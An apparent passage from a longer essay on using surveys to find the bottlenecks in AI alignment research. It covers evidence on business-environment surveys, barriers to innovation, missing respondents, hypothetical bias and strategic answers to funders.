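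Other economists have questioned how useful the scores are. If obstacles hold firms back, firms that report worse ones should perform worse. Commander and Svejnar (2011) and Commander and Nikoloski (2011) tested this by adding the scores to a statistical model of firms' output, and found little relationship between the two once they controlled for fixed differences between countries.

A firm's success can affect its own answer, for instance because profitable firms attract more officials looking for bribes. Studies of this type therefore often replace each firm's score with the average for similar firms nearby. Carlin and Schaffer argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because a local boom can raise the output of all those firms and attract officials to all of them. They also point out that firms in one country share the same courts and power grid. For this purpose, a sample of ten thousand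 firms in 29 countries is therefore closer to 29 independent cases than to ten thousand.

Their most important objection, which follows from the theory, is that firms' scores and output can be uncorrelated even if electricity matters a great deal. A bad electricity supply raises a firm's score and lowers its output, while high productivity raises both. In a sample that contains both effects, they can cancel each other out.

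Some studies of the same kind have found effects. In *Explaining Enterprise Performance in Developing Countries with Business Climate Survey Data*, Dethier, Hirn and Straub reviewed research based on surveys of more than 100,000 firms in 123 countries and concluded that various measures of infrastructure, finance, security, competition and regulation have a significant effect on firms' performance.

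The reply accounts for the null results, but it allows a worse score to go with higher output, lower output or no difference, so data on output can hardly count against the theory. A funder of alignment research would face the same problem. If groups that complained about compute published more than others, the funder could not tell whether the shortage was harmless or whether the best groups felt it most.

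### Asking managers for a number

In the 2012–14 round, when a manager rated something such as electricity as at least a minor obstacle, interviewers also asked whether the firm's total costs over the next year would rise, fall or stay the same without that obstacle. Managers who expected a fall then gave its size as a percentage.

Managers predicted an average saving of about 7% for a minor obstacle, 10% for a moderate one, 17% for a major one and 23% for a very severe one. The figures rose in nearly the same way for all eight obstacles in the analysis, so managers seem to have used the scale consistently. But they gave both answers in the same survey, and a manager who overestimates the cost of power cuts could easily do so in both.

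Many managers also seem to have misunderstood the question. About a quarter of those who expected their costs to change said that removing the obstacle would *raise* them. Carlin and Schaffer suspect that most of these managers meant the reverse, partly because such answers became rarer as the interview went on. The ratio of predicted cost decreases to predicted increases rose from about two to one for electricity, which came first, to about five to one for labour regulation, which came last. A funder who asks researchers an unfamiliar question like this could therefore start with a practice question.

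Russian data on power cuts offer a partial check. From managers' answers, Carlin and Schaffer estimated that Russian firms would save between 5% and 8% of their costs if electricity stopped being an obstacle. In the same survey, sales lost to power cuts came to about 0.9% of all sales. They conclude that lost sales greatly understate the true cost, which is plausible because firms also spend money on protection such as generators. But managers may have exaggerated, and the method may have raised the estimate. Carlin and Schaffer calculated average savings from about 14,400 of a possible 40,500 answers, leaving out those that were missing or did not predict lower costs, and then applied the averages to every firm that had reported an obstacle.

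This comparison leaves out skills. Better-trained workers can raise a firm's wage bill even when they are good for the business, so interviewers had asked about the effect of skills on sales instead of costs. Funders of alignment research would have a harder time, since research groups have neither sales nor an agreed unit of output. Funders could ask how many more experiments a group would finish without a given shortage, or how many months sooner it would finish them, but they could compare answers about compute and staff only if both used the same unit.

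Funders also could not add the answers together, because managers presumably assumed in each answer that all other obstacles stayed in place. For example, a group might say that enough compute would let it run four more experiments and that one more researcher would add none, then find that both together added five.

### Barriers that deter and barriers met on the way

Several studies of innovation found that the firms that innovated most also reported the most obstacles to innovation. Taken literally, this would suggest that obstacles help firms innovate.

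D'Este, Iammarino and colleagues (2012), in *What hampers innovation?*, explain it by separating two kinds of barrier. A *deterring* barrier stops a firm from trying to innovate at all. A *revealed* barrier is one a firm discovers by trying, and it may slow the work without ending it. They used a British survey covering 2002 to 2004 and counted how many of seven innovation activities, such as in-house research, training and buying new equipment, each firm had taken up. The table gives the share of firms that rated at least one barrier of each type highly important.

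| Type of barrier | No activities | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, including finance | 30.7% | 29.0% | 36.6% | 42.8% |
| Knowledge, including qualified staff | 12.1% | 10.8% | 13.1% | 15.2% |
| Market | 19.0% | 15.3% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| Regulation | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 18.5% |

Complaints were often most common among the firms least and most active in innovation. D'Este and colleagues found this U-shape for cost and market barriers after adjusting for size, sector, region and other differences between firms. They infer that some inactive firms had been put off innovating, while the most active had learned from experience how hard it is.

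The left side of the U depends on which firms the study counted. It excluded 3,126 firms that did not consider themselves innovative and reported no barriers, on the grounds that they probably did not want to innovate. About 2,800 firms with no activities remained. If all the excluded firms also had no activities, putting them back would cut the share of inactive firms reporting a serious cost barrier from 31% to about 14%, and complaints about cost would rise with activity instead of following a U.

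*Is money all?* (2013) attributes the original puzzle to this kind of selection. Firms with no interest in innovation do little of it and meet no obstacles, so including them makes complaints appear to increase with innovation. This can't be the whole explanation, because complaints about cost also rise from 29% to 43% among firms that were already doing some innovation.

The two kinds of barrier call for different help from funders. A team that reports long waits for GPUs halfway through a project has met a revealed barrier, and extra compute may speed up its work. A researcher who never started such a project because she could not see how to pay for it needs to know about available funding before she chooses her topic. A survey with a single "compute" option would record the same answer from both.

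### Why heavy users worry most

CSET found that the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough, which resembles the pattern among innovative firms. Under the shadow-cost theory, these users may worry most because their research gains most from compute, just as a more productive factory loses more in a power cut.

But the theory fits compute less well than electricity. It assumes that everyone faces the same supply, whereas research groups have very different amounts of compute. Carlin and Schaffer say that access to finance does not fit their model for a similar reason, because it is not a public input that all firms share. Larger firms reported *less* trouble with finance, the opposite of the pattern for skills. A heavy user of compute may complain more than other researchers because she may have better uses for it, or less because she already has more of it.

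Suppose, for example, that a group's output is A × √C, where C is its compute in thousands of GPU-hours and A is how productively it uses them. A small group with A = 1 and C = 4 would gain about 0.25 units of output from another thousand GPU-hours. A large group with A = 10 and C = 100 would gain about 0.5, so it has the stronger case for more compute even though it already uses 25 times as much. If the large group's A were only 2, it would gain about 0.1, and the small group would have the stronger case. A funder who knows only which group uses more compute can't tell which group would gain more, because that doesn't reveal A.

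Compute also differs from a national grid in that groups can buy more. A group free to rent GPUs at $3 an hour would keep renting until another hour was worth only $3 to it. If all groups could do this, they would all have the same shadow price, however much they used. So if another hour is worth $20 to a group, something must be stopping it from buying more, such as a small budget, a grant that can't be spent on cloud services or a shortage of the chips it needs. Its complaint about compute may be about one of these constraints, and a larger unrestricted grant might solve the problem as well as a gift of GPU-hours would.

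People also worry about future shortages. A group that spends most of its budget on compute has more to lose from a price rise or a lost contract than a group that spends little, even if both have enough today. The worry CSET found gives funders good reason to look closely at what heavy users would do with more compute, but it is weak evidence that the typical researcher is short of it.

Comparing complaints from similar groups would help. In all four low-income countries examined in detail on VoxEU, firms rated electricity a major obstacle, as firms in poor countries usually do. Firms in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Senegal complained unusually strongly even for their countries' income level, but those in Mozambique did not. In *A Framework for Cross-Country Comparisons of Public Infrastructure Constraints on Firm Growth*, the study behind that comparison, Carlin, Schaffer and Seabright found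 that priorities varied widely between countries and urged some caution about tying aid to the same improvements everywhere. A funder could similarly compare groups that train large models with one another and look for complaints that stand out.

### Who is missing from the survey

Everything so far concerns people who answered. The World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* recounts an example from the economist Ricardo Hausmann about those who could not. Hausmann asks what limits animal life in the Sahara. Many of the few animals that thrive there are camels, and hardly any are hippopotamuses. The absence of the animals that need the most water suggests that water is the constraint. A survey of the animals living there would mostly reach camels, which need less water, so it would reveal little about that constraint.

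The example comes from growth diagnostics, the search for an economy's most limiting constraint. The original paper by Hausmann and colleagues set out the method as a decision tree and discussed the evidence a country would need at each branch. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) later offered strategies for using the method, which it describes as a way of thinking and not a set of step-by-step instructions. Answers from existing firms can be part of the evidence, but they can't identify the constraint on their own. As the blogger shafiquejamal (2009) points out, asking builders, textile makers and paint producers about their problems would not explain why a country has no software industry. An analyst could instead check whether educated workers earn unusually high wages there, which would suggest that skills are scarce.

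A survey of alignment researchers could miss people affected by a compute shortage in several ways. Some leave for jobs elsewhere. Some never enter the field because they can't get the results they need for a first application. Others stay but choose projects that need little compute, like the CSET respondent quoted earlier, and so appear in the survey as researchers with no compute problem. CSET's list of published authors and people with AI jobs could reach this last group, but not someone who gave up before publishing or finding a job.

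Suppose 100 people want to do alignment research, and 40 of them have plans that need a lot of compute. Compute is scarce, so 20 of the 40 leave the field, 10 switch to projects that need little compute and stop thinking of it as a problem, and 10 carry on with difficulty. A survey of everyone still in the field finds 10 complaints among 80 people, or 12.5%. Then the shortage gets worse, and five of the last 10 leave. The next survey finds five complaints among 75 people, or just under 7%. The complaint rate has almost halved because the shortage drove out half the people who were complaining.

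Some researchers may avoid compute-heavy work for reasons other than the shortage, though. *What hampers innovation?* (D'Este, Iammarino and colleagues, 2008), an earlier paper from the same British survey, covers 9,330 firms that had introduced no new product or process. Of these, 3,595 reported no barriers, and about 60% of that group said that market conditions gave them no need to innovate. Many alignment researchers may likewise do theory because they think it is the most promising approach, and would keep doing it even if they had a thousand GPUs.

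To tell the two apart, a funder could ask current researchers which project they would have chosen if compute had been free, and ask people who left why they did. People who left are harder to find, and someone who dropped a project three years ago may no longer be able to judge what more compute would have done for it.

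## Hypothetical bias in answers about funding and resources

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. It could affect a researcher's answer about which project she would have chosen with free compute, because she never had to make that choice. Economists have studied this bias mainly by asking people what they would pay for something and comparing the answers with what people actually pay. The stated amounts are usually higher.

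One likely cause of hypothetical bias is that people give up nothing when they only imagine a purchase. Someone who says she would buy a $30 juicer keeps her money, and may never think about what she would have to give up to buy it. Likewise, a group leader can tell a funder that another 10,000 GPU-hours would be very valuable without deciding which position to leave unfilled to pay for them. She may also forget the work involved in using the compute, such as moving code to a new cluster and restarting jobs that crash.

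The bias may also arise because some people are unsure and lean towards yes, or want to please the interviewer. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* that economists have no comprehensive theory of the bias, so its size is hard to predict for a new kind of question.

### How economists measure the gap

In the standard experiment, economists divide people at random into two groups and offer both the same good. People in the first group say whether they would buy it, knowing that no money will change hands. People in the second group must pay if they say yes. Suppose 40 of 100 people in the first group say they would buy a $10 juicer, and 20 of 100 in the second group buy one. Chance decided who was in which group, so both groups should like juicers about equally. Stated demand is therefore twice real demand. (The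 numbers are illustrative, but a 1995 experiment did ask members of a church group to value an electric juicer.)

In other experiments, the same person first answers hypothetically and is then asked to pay. *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* explains that this prevents differences between two groups from producing the gap between hypothetical and actual payments. However, someone who has just said she would pay $10 may pay it to seem consistent. Murphy and colleagues found a smaller bias in experiments of this kind, as one would expect if people do this.

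Hypothetical bias doesn't appear every time. Murphy and colleagues describe experiments in which people consistently stated higher values for hunting permits than they paid, and another in which stated values for pints of strawberries matched real purchases.

### How large the gap is

Several teams have pooled the results of these experiments in meta-analyses. They usually divide the stated value by the real one, so a ratio of 1 means no bias and a ratio of 2 means that people said they would pay twice what they paid.

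*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) analysed 58 comparisons of actual and hypothetical values from 29 studies, and found that people overstated values by a factor of about three. Murphy and colleagues rechecked List and Gallet's data in a 2003 draft of their own paper. They disagreed with the coding of 16 comparisons and could not find two others in the original studies, but correcting these did not change the main conclusions.

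A bigger problem was a single study with ratios of 28.20 and 25.79, which alone would add about 0.9 to a simple average of 58 ratios. The study also used different methods to obtain the stated and real values, which may explain some of the gap between them.

Murphy and colleagues then collected only studies that used the same method to measure hypothetical and actual values. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) later covered far more studies, and *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) reported Penn and Hu's average. The newest general review of the four is *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020).

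| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | about 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | 908 | about 2 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |

The means are much higher than the medians because the ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. For example, five studies with ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 7.6 would have a mean of 2.6 but a median of 1.4. In Murphy and colleagues' collection, the ratios ran from 0.76 to 25.08, and dropping the highest one would lower the mean from 2.60 to about 2.33.

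In the typical comparison, people overstate values by about 40%. The familiar claim that they overstate by a factor of two or three describes the mean. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) found an average gap of only 21% in 77 studies of consumer goods.

These reviews agree partly because they share evidence. Atozou and colleagues, for instance, included the papers reviewed by List and Gallet and by Murphy and colleagues. The reviews also all treat what people pay in experiments as their true values. Wuyang Hu told Crane that even the twofold gap could be an underestimate, because people in an experiment may know that someone is watching them spend.

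A funder can't simply divide researchers' answers by 1.4. People in these experiments spend their own money, or money the experimenter has given them to keep. A researcher describing a grant would be spending the funder's money, and she may overlook what else it could have bought.

### Warnings, certainty questions and budget reminders

The simplest remedy is a warning, which economists call a cheap-talk script. Before asking the question, the interviewer tells respondents that people often name higher sums in surveys than they would really pay, and asks them not to do so. Crane reports that Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis found that warnings closed 41% of the gap between stated and actual payments. In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2019) examined 67 studies and found that warnings lowered stated values by about 20%.

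These two figures are compatible. If people say they would pay $200 but would really pay $100, a 20% cut brings their answer down to $160, which closes 40% of the gap.

Asking people how certain they are seems to work better. In the juicer example, an economist could ask the 40 people who said yes to rate their certainty from 0 to 10, and count only those who gave at least 8. If 22 did, the corrected figure would be close to the 20 people who really bought one. In Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis, certainty questions closed 99% of the gap on average.

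The weakness is that the analyst chooses the cut-off. Counting only people who answered 10 might leave 12 buyers, which is too few. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, confirmed that this method works better than warnings, but found strong evidence that it can correct the bias completely or even overcorrect it. An average close to 99% can therefore include studies that corrected too much and others that corrected too little. An analyst can't tell which has happened without real payments to compare.

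A third remedy is to remind people of their budget and of other things they could buy. This addresses the likely cause directly, but its separate effect is harder to establish. Penn and Hu found in 2019 that warnings worked better when they came with such a reminder. Their 2023 analysis found that scripts consisting mainly of reminders did not change how much a certainty question lowered the stated value, but this doesn't show whether reminders reduce the bias on their own.

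Atozou and colleagues provide a rough estimate of the remedies' combined effect. The median ratio was 1.58 in comparisons without any remedy and 1.08 in those with one, while the means were 2.52 and 1.42. Economists who used remedies may also have designed better studies in other ways, so the remedies may not explain the whole difference. Persuading respondents that their answers will have consequences can also reduce the bias, but it can create other problems when the respondents are researchers hoping for a grant.

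Murphy and colleagues found less hypothetical bias when people chose between options than when they named a sum, possibly because the options reminded them of alternatives. Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis also found less bias in choice experiments, in which people compare several options with different features and prices.

This is a reason to prefer some of CSET's questions to others. Compute was a popular choice when respondents could tick several kinds of government help, but much less popular when they had to name one first priority for a doubled budget. The options differed, so hypothetical bias may not explain the contrast, but in the second question respondents at least had to choose between compute and hiring. A funder could go further by asking researchers to divide $200,000 between compute and staff, and then asking how certain they are that they would really divide it that way.

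### What scientists said they would do with unrestricted money

Fast Grants was a programme that gave quick funding for COVID-19 research from April 2020. Its founders, the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu, made more than 260 grants that year. Their later survey of the recipients included a well-known hypothetical question about research money.

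The founders reported the results in an article in Future, an online magazine. Of the recipients, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. 81% said their research would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely. The founders concluded that the American funding system prevents excellent scientists from doing the work they think best.

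According to *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), a news story in *Nature*, 81 recipients answered this question, which was about "unconstrained, permanent funding". Scientists with permanent funding don't have to worry about renewing their grants, so some of the 78% may have been thinking about security. They might change much less if a funder only removed the restrictions on their current grants.

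The question also leaves out other obstacles to ambitious research. A scientist who moves to a new field still has to learn its methods, publish in its journals and keep her students employable. She can easily forget these obstacles when she imagines having more freedom. The founders did not remove the restrictions for some recipients and compare them with the rest, so nobody knows how many would have changed course.

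The same survey asked about the grants recipients had actually received, and 64% said the work would not have happened without one. This question is hypothetical too, since it asks recipients to imagine not having the grant. The founders thought most of these scientists might well have got the money elsewhere eventually. If they are right, many respondents exaggerated how much they had needed the grant, or were thinking only of work done in time to help with the pandemic.

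Some behavioural evidence suggests that freer funding changes research. Azoulay and colleagues (2011) compared leading biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private philanthropy, with others funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. The institute's grants are larger, longer and generally less restrictive. Its scientists changed direction more often and published more high-impact papers, but also more low-impact ones.

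These results are consistent with the Fast Grants answers, but they can't confirm the 78% figure. They also don't show how much of the effect came from having fewer restrictions, because the two kinds of grant differ in several ways.

### Imaginary grants with random terms

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, designed more careful hypothetical questions. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American institutions and analysed 4,175 responses. Each professor imagined receiving a grant that could pay for any research project. Chance determined its size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. The professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would make possible:

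| Change | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Increase speed | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% |

Only a third of these professors prioritized moving away from their current work, while 62% of Fast Grants recipients said they would work outside their usual field. The surveys differed in respondents, wording and the number of answers allowed. Fast Grants recipients could report several changes, but Myers and Tham allowed professors only two, so choosing a new direction meant giving up another answer.

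Randomising the terms also protects some of the results from hypothetical bias. If every professor exaggerated her appetite for risk by the same amount, the 53% would be too high, but a comparison between professors offered large and small grants would still be correct because the exaggeration would cancel out. It would not cancel out if larger imaginary grants led to more exaggeration. Myers and Tham found that changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% shifted the share choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

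In a second experiment, a donor offered two imaginary grants. The professors saw the length of both but the amount of only the shorter one, and named the amount that would make the longer one equally attractive. Myers and Tham summarised the answers with a formula for a grant's value:

value = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ)

A is the amount, D is the duration in years, and α allows for differences between professors. A higher γ means that professors care more about money relative to time. Myers and Tham estimated γ at about 0.77, which means that professors valued a 1% larger grant more than three times as much as a 1% longer one. For a typical short grant in the experiment, worth about $782,000 over three and a half years, professors would give up about $57,000 for one more year. Excluding the tenth of professors most willing to trade money for time lowers this to about $34,000.

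This question is better than asking whether more time would help, because it puts a price on the extra time, but the money the professors gave up was hypothetical. Myers and Tham checked the salaries that professors reported against public records where these existed. The correlation was about 0.75, and the two figures differed by less than 30% for roughly three-quarters of the professors. Most respondents therefore seem to have answered attentively and honestly, but they could still have misjudged what they would do with a million dollars.

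The direct check for hypothetical bias would be to give out real grants with randomly assigned terms. Myers and Tham ruled this out as too expensive, since the median grant at these institutions is $300,000 over three years, and two groups of 100 such grants would cost $60 million. A cheaper check would use real offers of the same trade, more time for less money, such as an NIH scheme introduced in 2015.

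Myers and Tham also came close to asking about bottlenecks. They asked the professors whether they would spend none, some or a lot of the imaginary grant on each of five inputs. They counted "some" as one point and "a lot" as two, then calculated each input's share of a professor's points. On average, salaries for other people received 34% of the points; equipment, data and supplies 21%; the professor's own salary 18%; travel 18%; and training for the professor 8%.

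These are not shares of the money, because a professor who would spend $900,000 on staff and $10,000 on travel, and answered "a lot" and "some", would count as putting a third of her grant into travel. Professors could also answer "a lot" for every input. Myers and Tham used the rough scale because pilot interviews showed that exact amounts were too hard to give, partly because most researchers don't know what inputs cost. Alignment researchers who have never rented a large cluster or hired an engineer may have the same difficulty.

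As the imaginary grant grew, professors gave a smaller share of their points to other people's salaries and a larger share to their own salary and training. They may have doubted that they could hire more good people, or their own time may have been the main limit, but Myers and Tham could not tell which. Myers and Tham also had no records of how these professors spent real grants, so it is unknown whether the answers overstate spending on staff more than spending on equipment.

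### When a ranking survives the bias

A funder choosing between compute and staff may not need accurate values as long as the order is right. If researchers overstate the value of every input by the same factor, the order holds. Suppose, for illustration, that they value a package of compute at 300 and an engineer's time at 200, in any common unit, and that the two cost the same. Compute then ranks first with or without the overstatement.

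| Input | Stated value | True value if researchers overstate both by a factor of 2 | True value if they overstate compute by 3 and the engineer by 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Engineer | 200 | 100 | about 143 |

The order reverses in the last column, so a funder who followed the survey would buy the wrong input. This happens whenever the ratio between the two biases is larger than the ratio between the stated values. Here researchers state 1.5 times as much value for compute as for the other input, but they overstate compute by a factor about 2.1 times as large (3 divided by 1.4). If they had valued compute at 600, it would still come first after the correction, at 200.

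One pattern in the experiments is less worrying than it looks. Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grows with the stated value. Their simplest model predicts that people who say $7.18 would really pay $3.89, while people who say $26.55 would pay $10.24. The ratio rises from about 1.8 to 2.6, but the good with the higher stated value still has the higher real one. A bias that depends only on the stated value in this way shrinks the differences between inputs without changing their order. (Part of the pattern may be chance, because a random error that raises a stated value also raises its ratio.)

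The bias can reverse the order only if it differs between inputs for some other reason. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that it was larger for specialty goods, so it can depend on what people are valuing. But evidence is mixed even on the most studied distinction, between private goods, which people buy for themselves, and public goods, such as a cleaner environment. List and Gallet found less bias for private goods. Atozou and colleagues found almost the same median ratio for both, 1.41 and 1.39, and cite another meta-analysis that found more bias for private goods.

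None of these reviews compares the bias for compute with the bias for staff or other research inputs, and Myers and Tham's survey has no data on real spending to compare with its answers. Funders therefore have no measured correction to apply to answers about compute or staff.

Economists often expect less hypothetical bias for goods that people are used to buying. An academic who has hired several assistants but always used free university GPUs might therefore overstate the value of compute more than that of staff. A group that pays a cloud bill every month but has never employed an engineer might overstate the value of an engineer more, because it imagines one who needs no recruiting, training or supervision. The bias could differ between groups as well as between inputs, so a single correction for the whole field might make some answers less accurate.

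Even a bias that inflates all ratings equally can mislead a funder when the survey uses a limited scale. If researchers double their true ratings of 6 and 8 on a scale that stops at 10, both inputs score 10 and the difference disappears. An equal bias also matters when the funder compares an input with something outside the survey. Suppose a group says that $100,000 of compute would be worth $150,000 to it. If that is a twofold overstatement, the compute is worth $75,000 to the group, and the funder would do better to keep the money for another group, even if compute is what this one needs most.

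A funder could use small grants to measure whether hypothetical answers overstate some inputs more than others. It could ask 60 groups to divide $20,000 between compute and staff time, after telling a random half that the money is imaginary and the other half that they will receive it and must spend it as they say. If the first half put 70% into compute and the second half put in 45%, hypothetical answers would be overstating compute relative to staff. The grants would total $600,000, all of which would still pay for research, but with only 30 groups in each half, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference.

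## How the prospect of funding shapes answers

CSET's respondents might have hoped to influence government policy, but none of them could win a grant by ticking "compute". When a funder runs its own survey just before starting a programme for compute or salaries, however, a respondent may realise that her answer could bring her group money. She may then answer strategically, choosing her answer for its effect on the funder rather than its accuracy.

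Hypothetical bias can arise even when a respondent has nothing to gain. A strategic respondent may know what limits her research but have a reason to say something else. Answering truthfully can also serve her best, depending on the question and on what the funder will do with the answer. A question or procedure is incentive compatible when this is the case.

### Which questions reward the truth

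Carson and Groves (2011) explain and extend their 2007 theory in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*. They call a survey question consequential if respondents believe their answers may influence a decision they care about. Such a question gives respondents a reason to answer in whatever way they think will get the decision they want. If nobody will act on the answers, or respondents don't care what happens, every answer serves them equally well, so economic theory can't predict which one they will give.

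Carson and Groves therefore dismiss much of the research on hypothetical bias. They call experiments in which the hypothetical answers affect nothing, as in many of these studies, "completely useless" for learning how people answer consequential questions. Dismissing this research probably goes too far for a funder, because a researcher who expects her answer to matter can still forget how much work it takes to use extra compute.

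In the theory's simplest case, a city asks residents whether to build a park and charge each of them $50 in tax. More yes votes make the park more likely. If one resident's yes raises the probability by p, then by voting yes instead of no she gains

p × (value to her of having the park and paying the tax − value to her of having neither)

This is positive only if she prefers the park at that price, so she can't do better than to vote truthfully, however others vote. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) prove this formally in *Truth in Consequentiality*. The proof assumes that residents care about the outcome, the city can make them pay, and the vote concerns a single project.

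Voluntary payment changes the incentive. If a charity asks people whether they would give $50 towards a park, someone who wants the park has a reason to say yes, because that encourages the charity to start raising money. They can then give nothing and hope that others pay. Similarly, a shopper who might want a new product has a reason to tell the manufacturer that they would buy it, since they can decide later.

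Carson, Groves and Machina compared such questions in a 2000 draft published in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference*. The research questions in the last column are illustrative.

| What the question offers | Is truth the best answer? | A similar question from a research funder |
|---|---|---|
| A new public good that everyone must pay for | Yes | Should we build a shared cluster and cut every grant by 5% to pay for it? |
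| A new public good that depends on voluntary payments | No | Would your group contribute to a shared cluster? |
| A new product | No | Would your group buy time on a cluster if we built one? |
| One of two new public goods | Yes | Should we build a cluster or run a training programme? |
| A change to an existing product | Yes, but it doesn't show how much people would use | Should our cluster switch to faster chips at a higher hourly price? |

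To illustrate the last row, Carson, Groves and Machina imagine a bar owner who asks customers whether to replace the only draught beer, at $1, with an imported one at $2. A customer who says yes because she wants the import gets it but loses the $1 beer.

If a funder asks whether more compute would help its research, a group that might find any use for it should say yes, because the funder would pay and the group could turn the compute down later. The incentive reverses if the group expects to pay for subsidised GPU-hours and thinks its answer will set the price. It then has reason to seem unable to afford much.

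Questions with more than two options create another problem. In the 1970s Gibbard and Satterthwaite independently proved that, unless people's possible preferences are limited, any such question will sometimes give someone a reason to answer untruthfully. For example, a researcher may prefer that the funder run workshops, with paying for staff her second choice and buying compute her last. If she thinks workshops have no chance, she should answer "staff" to help keep compute from winning. A survey that asks whether compute, talent, ideas or money is the bottleneck encourages the same tactical voting if respondents expect the funder to support whichever answer wins.

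### When consequences improve answers and when they spoil them

Vossler and colleagues tested the theory with 220 people in Quebec City. Each voted yes or no on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of C$10 to C$75. For 165 participants, the votes could lead to real planting and real payments. In the simplest version, the researchers rolled a 12-sided die to pick one proposal, then carried it out with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. The other 55 participants paid nothing and knew only that the researchers would pass the results to policymakers.

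Participants valued a medium-sized project at an average of C$45.05 in the simplest real-payment version and C$59.63, or 32% more, in the survey-only group. After voting, they rated from 1 to 6 how far they believed the authorities would take their choices into account. Vossler and colleagues estimated that survey-only participants who answered about 4 or more placed a value on the trees that was not statistically different from that of people who faced real payments.

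However, these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so people who trust the government to listen may differ in other ways from people who don't. With only 55 people in the survey-only group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

A funder that stresses how much the answers matter may encourage researchers to exaggerate. The Quebec participants were voting on trees at a stated cost to themselves, but a researcher who asks a funder for compute is spending the funder's money, so the more she believes in her influence, the more reason she has to overstate her need.

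An experiment in India came closer to her situation. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, brought together 1,345 owners of very small businesses in groups of about five neighbours. Owners ranked everyone in their group, including themselves, on measures such as profits, income and household assets. The researchers told a random half that the rankings were only for research, and told the other half that whoever ranked highest would receive extra tickets in a lottery for a $100 grant.

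The correlation between the rankings and the truth was 30% to 34% lower when the tickets were at stake. People favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. They did so even though each first place earned only one ticket in a group that already held about 100, a number the researchers hadn't told participants. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, later reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

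The owners had useful knowledge that they could distort. In a separate ranking with nothing at stake, they predicted whose profits a grant would increase most, which is a question about marginal product. The average grant returned about 9.5% of its value per month, but grants to owners whom their neighbours ranked in the top third returned 24% to 30%.

### Why the size of the awards matters

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they affect the two sides only through the receiver's action. They can still be informative if the two sides want similar enough things.

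Suppose a researcher needs people more than compute. She gets a value of 10 from each $1 million spent on people and 4 from each $1 million spent on compute. The funder offers $1 million for salaries to anyone who reports a shortage of people, and a compute award to anyone who reports a shortage of compute.

| Compute award | Value to her if she says "people" | Value to her if she says "compute" |
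|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | 4 |
| $2 million | 10 | 8 |
| $2.5 million | 10 | 10 |
| $3 million | 10 | 12 |

If the awards are equal, she does best by telling the truth. Once the compute award exceeds $2.5 million, she gains by asking for compute. Researchers who really need compute ask for it too, so everyone gives the same answer and the funder learns nothing. If the funder believes that answer and enlarges the compute award, she has even more reason to ask for compute. The funder also wastes money, because $3 million in salaries would have been worth 30 to her.

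Under the same model, a funder should distrust exact requests more than rough ones. Suppose groups need anywhere from 0 to 100,000 GPU-hours, with every figure equally likely, and each wants 10,000 more than the funder thinks it needs. If the funder granted whatever number they named, they would all add 10,000. If it instead accepted only the answers "small" and "large", and granted 15,000 GPU-hours for the first and 65,000 for the second, groups that need less than 30,000 would do best to say "small" and the rest to say "large", assuming they mind getting too much as much as too little. The funder would then learn whether each group needs more or less than 30,000. If each group wanted an extra 25,000 or more, the funder would learn nothing even from these two answers.

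People are often more honest than the theory predicts. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several experiments in which human senders revealed more than they had reason to, as well as evidence that receivers may put too much weight on biased messages. Some researchers will therefore probably tell funders the truth against their own interest, but funders won't know which ones.

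A group's answer about how to divide a fixed total deserves more trust than its answer about whether it needs more. If a group will receive $1 million and the funder will split it as the group asks, every extra dollar for compute is a dollar less for salaries, so the group harms itself by exaggerating its need for compute. This works only if the total doesn't depend on the group's answer.

The protection weakens if the funder pools the answers to divide a budget for the whole field. If five groups want compute to receive 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the budget, the average is 40%. The last group can raise it to 48% by answering 100% instead of 60%. If the funder uses the median, the middle answer, the result stays at 40% and the group gains nothing by exaggerating. Under the median, no group can gain by misstating its preference, as long as each group has one favourite share and likes other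 shares less the further they are from it.

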